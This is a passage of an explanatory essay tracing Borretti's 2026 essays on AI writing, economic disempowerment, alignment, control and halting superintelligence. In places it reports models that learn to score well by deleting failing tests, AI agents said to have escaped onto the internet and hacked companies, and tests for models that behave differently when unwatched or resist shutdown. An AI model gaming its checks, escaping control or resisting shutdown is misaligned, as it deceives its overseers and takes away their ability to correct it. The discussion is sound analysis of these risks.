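Four weeks later, in *Human Routers of Machine Words*, Borretti attacked people who let AI write for them. The essay opens with crude, sexual insults, which put some readers off the rest. He argues against the common defence that the ideas are the author's and only the writing is the AI's. He objects that nobody can test this, because other people have only the text to go by, and if it is bad, the author can always say that the ideas were better.

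He also doubts that the ideas exist in finished form before anyone writes them down. If a scanner could read them from the brain, he expects it would find a contradictory mess of memory, feeling and intuition. Writing forces people to make the mess precise, which shows them which parts are incoherent. He quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who described a writer putting down "because" and then stopping, realising that there is no reason to give. Borretti thinks such failures teach people to drop bad ideas early and improve the rest.

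His own example is a programming language as fast as C and as flexible as Lisp. Anyone can imagine one, but the two goals conflict once someone works out the details. When zx321 (2026) posted *Human Routers of Machine Words* on Hacker News, a reader called Animats replied that just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it runs, largely solve this problem. Most things that could change in a flexible program rarely do, so the compiler can produce fast code for the usual case. But such a compiler complicates the language's runtime, and Borretti had left garbage collection out of Austral to avoid such complexity.

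Borretti worries that an AI will supply the missing reason where Weizenbaum's writer would have stopped. It is eager to please and turns a vague prompt into fluent paragraphs, so readers have to check every "because" and "therefore" themselves. This is consistent with his view that models understand, because he says the essay isn't about what AI can do. He says he would object to hearing the same few AI voices everywhere even if they wrote well.

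Another reader, conradludgate, in the discussion that zx321 started, described a habit that fits Borretti's argument less easily. This reader talks an idea over with a model for at least half an hour and, if it still seems worth sharing, has the model write the first draft, usually for colleagues. Otherwise the idea would probably never get written up. Someone who spends half an hour typing out claims and answering questions is already doing much of the testing that Borretti values. The danger is that the model's draft may add connections that the person never worked out. How much that matters depends on how carefully the person checks the draft, and on whether the model pointed out weak reasoning during the conversation or just agreed.

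Borretti softened his position a little in the same discussion. He told someone who writes English as a third language that "translation is fine". He defended his tone by pointing to the AI-written papers reaching scientific journals, and hoped that harsh words would make such writing more damaging to people's reputations. When a reader suggested there was a middle ground between accepting all AI writing and insulting its users, he answered, "Maybe you're right."

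He was firmer with a reader who compared the essay to Plato's complaint that writing would ruin people's memories. Borretti replied that writing, calculators and search engines each replace one skill, while the companies building AI intend it to do all cognitive work, and asked, "Past a certain point, what is left of the human?"

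## How he became alarmed about AI, June to November 2026

Later in June 2026, Borretti asked who would hold power once AI did most of the work. He started a newsletter on 18 August and published its thirteenth issue on 21 November. All but one of the issues, which was about a bug in his journal app, dealt with AI or the future. In *The Education of a Doomer*, published on 8 September, he explains how he went from optimism about AI to being "extremely concerned", going through his old and new views on economics, alignment, control and stagnation.

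### Economics

Borretti used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, to have effects similar to those of past automation. By his estimate, people have automated 99% of the jobs of 1790, and they became richer and healthier without mass unemployment. He thought the economy would grow so much after AGI that even a small niche for humans might be bigger than today's whole economy. If no jobs were left, he would live on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, and he already knew he would enjoy reading, writing code and seeing friends.

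He still thinks this could happen. He changed his mind when he asked why a state would keep paying people who produce nothing it needs and have no power over it.

He works this out most fully in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*. Truck drivers can stop an economy, police can stand aside during a protest, and soldiers can mutiny, so even a dictator depends on other people. Borretti condenses this into a formula:

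Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

A group has a say in how its country is run if it can fight or withhold vital work, and can organise to do so. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and illiterate. Soviet workers could read and ran a modern economy, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organise. Advanced AI could take away all three abilities at once by doing the vital work, fighting the wars and monitoring each citizen.

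New kinds of jobs might not help. Borretti quotes Alex Imas, who expects employment to move into "relational" work such as therapy, teaching and cooking for private clients, where customers want a human. Borretti answers that if the world's podcasters and craft brewers went on strike, nothing would happen. Those are easy examples, and Imas also lists nurses and childcare workers. But if machines could do those jobs adequately, strikes by nurses and childcare workers would also lose much of their force.

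The theory seems to predict that countries become less free as their workers move into services, but the opposite has happened. Borretti replies that services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in the rest of the economy can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from dockers' leverage. He admits he doesn't much like this answer, because it makes the theory hard to test until AI has replaced the dockers too. He thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that institutions carry on out of habit, perhaps for long enough to get through the dangerous period.

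### The permanent underclass

The "permanent underclass" is an online idea that AI will soon do all office work, end social mobility and leave everyone without capital stuck at the bottom. Some people conclude that they should get rich quickly or join an AI company for the shares. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), Borretti argues that neither would save them.

He starts by assuming that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. He doesn't claim to prove this and is interested in what would follow. In his scenario, by 2036 or earlier, a few human executives head companies run by machines. The state taxes these companies and pays welfare to everyone else, who spend it on food and rent.

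In Borretti's scenario, the owners are the next to lose their wealth. They no longer do anything useful, and what they own consists of legal claims that the state enforces. When the state wants their factories for a war for survival, they sue to keep them, so it takes their shares. The next morning, the AI running the arms maker Raytheon has generals and members of Congress on its board, and it continues making missiles. Governments today have good reason not to do this, because people stop investing and working hard if they expect the state to rob them. Borretti thinks an obedient AI would keep working anyway.

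Competition between states then pushes officials and generals out of decision-making. People need sleep and take in information slowly, while an AI could organise a counterattack before the president was awake. States that leave more decisions to AI beat those that wait for humans. Leaders keep their titles and choose from options that AI has written.

Borretti argues that perfect alignment would not fix this. Humans might live in comfort, but they would depend on machines they could not resist, which could kill them at any time. He compares humans in this position to pets. This is what he means by disempowerment, and he objects to it even if the machines are kind.

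### Where the chain might break

Seizing the owners' property is easy only if the rich have little control over the state. In *On Vulgar Materialism*, published just before the underclass essay, Borretti argues that they have little. Russia's oligarchs could not stop the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although they lost their yachts and villas in the West because of it. The East India Company once ruled much of India, but Parliament curbed its power when it grew too strong. American regulators can wipe out the billions Pfizer has spent on a drug by refusing to approve it. Borretti grants that lobbying sometimes works, but he notes that a company can't levy taxes or carry out a drone strike.

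These cases show that rich people can't veto what governments do, but not that governments usually take everything from them. When Pfizer loses a drug, for example, its shareholders still own the company. A state that can tax the machines may have no reason to seize them in peacetime, which is why Borretti's argument depends on a war at this point.

Borretti's explanation of why billionaires struggle to buy political change also works against him. He says most of the people they hire waste the money, and finding the few good ones takes time they can't delegate, but capable AI would solve that problem. The blogger L Rudolf L made a similar point in December 2024, well before Borretti's essay. He argued that capital will by default matter more than ever after AGI, because its owners will be able to buy results directly instead of having to find and attract talented people. Both writers think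 states would have less reason to care about ordinary people, but they disagree about how safe the owners would be. That safety depends largely on whether the AI at Raytheon obeys the company's shareholders or the government, and Borretti simply assumes it obeys whoever holds the legal title.

He himself raises another objection, comparative advantage, which is the economist David Ricardo's idea that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 10 machine parts or answer 20 letters, while a person can design one part or answer five. To answer five letters, the AI gives up designing 2.5 parts, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to answer letters and the AI to design parts.

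That gives the person a job, but not necessarily good pay. The AI could answer the same five letters in a quarter of an hour, so if an hour of AI time costs $4, nobody will pay the person more than $1 an hour. Wages stay high only if AI time stays scarce and expensive. The economics writer Noah Smith, who was not answering Borretti either, argued in 2024 that it might, because computing power is limited. Borretti assumes that AI is cheaper at everything, which makes this outcome unlikely, though he says he would welcome a rigorous case for it. By his theory, even a well-paid letter-writer would have no leverage, because AI could do the work instead.

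### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims or values that its makers or users intend. In *Possible Futures* (2026), Borretti distinguishes intent alignment, in which an AI does only what its operator would approve of, from value alignment, in which it follows an impersonal system of values. If a company's director told an AI to hide a fraud, an intent-aligned system would obey, while a value-aligned one might refuse.

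Borretti used to hope that alignment would be a normal engineering problem that people would solve through experiments. Early language models had learned from human writing and seemed very human. They could explain why an act was good or bad under a given moral system, and they were too weak to do much damage when they went wrong.

He changed his mind because of reinforcement learning, which he says has been the main way to improve models since about 2024. A model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and an automatic check scores the result. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model can also score well by deleting the test its program fails, training can make that more likely too. Borretti says models trained this way have become harder to understand and more often misaligned. He also says reinforcement learning agents behave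 "exactly like Yudkowsky says", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that a powerful AI could pursue goals its makers never wanted.

He names no incidents in the essay, but several had recently happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI that escaped in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. This is strong evidence that models that discuss ethics fluently may still do serious harm while working on a task. "Exactly" is too strong, though, because Yudkowsky's central prediction is about machines much more capable than these.

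By then Borretti had attacked the hope that alignment would settle everything. In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026), the first issue of his newsletter, he describes a plan he thinks many people in AI share: solve alignment, build artificial superintelligence (ASI) and let it run the world for our benefit. ASI means AI much better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

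Borretti complains that believers in aligned ASI can answer any objection by definition. If asked whether people would be powerless, they say an aligned AI would care about human agency, so that outcome would be a failure of alignment. If asked what happens to democracy when the state needs nobody's labour, they say the AIs will be in charge and will prevent anything bad. He compares this to solving politics by finding the right dictator, who would choose the right successor, and so on forever. He says people would laugh at that, but many influential people accept it when the dictator is an aligned ASI. Because the idea guarantees every good outcome and rules out every bad one, he suspects that it is incoherent and that people believe it because they want to.

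An alignment researcher could reply that defining a goal is different from claiming to have reached it. A safe bridge is one that doesn't collapse, but engineers still have to find out whether a particular bridge is safe. Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests nobody is watching, or whether it resists being switched off. They can test thousands of copies before release, which nobody can do with a dictator. Many of them also want AI that accepts human correction, and don't want it to rule.

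This reply successfully defends alignment as a field of research, and Borretti hasn't shown that the concept is incoherent. But he is right that alignment leaves the political questions open. Somebody has to give an intent-aligned AI its orders or choose the values of a value-aligned one. A safety test can't determine who should have that power, or how everyone else could remove them from it.

### Control

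Borretti had assumed, without thinking about it much, that people would want to stay in charge of AI and would succeed if they solved alignment. He now expects people to hand over control.

One reason is competition. Every company might prefer a world where humans make the decisions, but each gains an advantage by leaving more decisions to AI, so they all do it. His stronger claim is that people will give up control willingly because they will think, correctly, that AI will do a better job.

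He says he came to believe this slowly, through many small observations. He read a paper against using language models in mathematics and reviewed a book about life after AGI, and found that AI had written both. He also noticed that people who used to argue online now post screenshots of ChatGPT's answers without checking them. He asks readers when they last made a major decision without consulting an AI.

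These are anecdotes from someone who hates AI writing and spends a lot of time where it is common. Asking a chatbot about a job offer is also different from letting it decide, since the person can ignore the advice. But his stronger claim is about what people would willingly give up, and habits are reasonable evidence of that.

He worries most about his own trade. He grants that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has probably made programmers more productive and their code messier. But people who used to discuss compilers and type systems now talk about prompts and "agentic harnesses", the software around a model, and he thinks there is little left to learn. He had concluded in *Human Bottlenecks*, less than four months earlier, that AI made education more valuable.

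### Why programming for pleasure needs other people

Some years ago, Borretti planned to manage AI agents at work once AI took over software engineering, and to keep designing languages and writing essays in his free time because he enjoyed it. In *No Man Is an Island* (October 2026), he says the free-time part of the plan has not worked out.

He argues that long, difficult intellectual work needs a shared body of earlier work and steady motivation. Curiosity comes and goes, so people also need to feel that their work is useful to others, which they judge partly by the esteem of their peers. A community provides all of this, since each person who publishes a library or cites a paper gives someone else material to build on or a reason to continue.

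AI breaks this exchange. If Borretti publishes a fix for an obscure bug, the next programmer with that bug will ask Claude, which may give the answer without naming him. If he designs a new language, few people will care, because they no longer read the code. An AI may use his library without the person using the AI learning that he exists. Programmers can still write as much code as they like for themselves, but they have no reason to publish it.

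In a companion essay, *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* (2026), he says nobody would have cared about Austral if Claude Code had existed when he was starting out. As a teenager he made friends by asking for help with Linux in chatrooms, and today he would ask Claude. Seven weeks before this essay, he had written that he never worried about life without work. He now doubts that people could fill such a life with friendship, because they meet through work and study.

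Chess is a counterexample. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, and people still study it, play it and admire each other's skill. Borretti could answer that chess players want to beat each other, whereas programmers want to make something useful. But hardly anyone needed Austral. The programmer who runs alopex.li spent a morning reading its specification and found the ideas worth arguing with, despite not wanting to use it for everyday projects. That programmer was designing a rival language, though, so the example also supports Borretti. His audience was largely other people who made things, and it will shrink if they stop.

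### Stagnation and the future he wanted

Borretti discusses stagnation to explain why he was hopeful in the first place, and says his beliefs about it did not change. Born in 1994, he grew up reading about molecular machines and interstellar travel, while the new technology around him was mostly thinner screens. AI made the future he had read about feel within reach for the first time in his life.

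Two days later, in *The Other Road*, Borretti wrote that he "never cared about AI", because he wants technology that improves his own mind, not a machine that thinks for him. This seems to conflict with the excitement he had just described, and with *And Yet It Understands*, where he recalls being astonished by an image generator for days. He may mean that he cared about AI only as a way to get the other technologies sooner, since he calls it a stopgap.

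### Stopping superintelligence

Borretti thinks people should not build ASI if even an aligned one would leave them powerless. In *On Inevitability* (31 August 2026), he argues against the common belief that nobody can prevent it from being built. He first asks by what date ASI is supposed to be inevitable. Almost anything is inevitable over a million years, including human extinction, and that is no reason to bring it about now.

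He thinks governments could control the AI industry over the next ten years. There are effectively two leading companies, he argues, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars on small advances and hire from the same small group of experts. Even North Korea built a nuclear weapon, he adds, but only America and China are racing to build advanced AI. To those who say artificial superintelligence (ASI) is too valuable to give up, he replies that humans would probably not receive the benefits, and that rich countries already block useful things such as nuclear power and new houses. He expects China to cooperate because losing control of AI would be just as bad for China.

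This is a good argument that governments could slow AI down today. It is weaker over ten years, because as methods spread and matching an older model gets cheaper, an agreement would have to cover more and more companies. Borretti's hopes for China are also hard to reconcile with the underclass essay, in which rivalry forces every state to put machines in command. If rivals can agree not to build ASI, they might also agree to keep humans in charge of their armies. He could reply that a few giant data centres are easier to inspect than a general's decisions.

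Borretti accuses many people in AI safety of never considering a halt because they think ASI is certain to come and will be wonderful if it goes well. He quotes Soares, who wrote that aligned superintelligence is the best way to turn the universe's resources into flourishing. Soares is a poor example, because in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. A person can want aligned ASI eventually and still oppose anyone building ASI now.

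Borretti's later essays are less certain about what will happen. In *Possible Futures*, on 12 November, he described outcomes ranging from human extinction to a "mundane future" in which people keep their jobs, and asked readers to support ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international agreement to stop ASI. Four days later, in *ASI as a Black Box*, he argued that very little about what an ASI could do, such as whether it could persuade anyone of anything, follows from the definition of ASI. This was a more cautious view than in June, when he wrote of "omnipotent masters".

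On 21 November, Borretti responded in *Re: Riemann* (2026) to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He compared Alpöge's statement that he was left "in awe" of Claude with the novelist Ayn Rand's account of the Apollo 11 launch, in which she rejoiced that humans had planned and controlled such enormous power.
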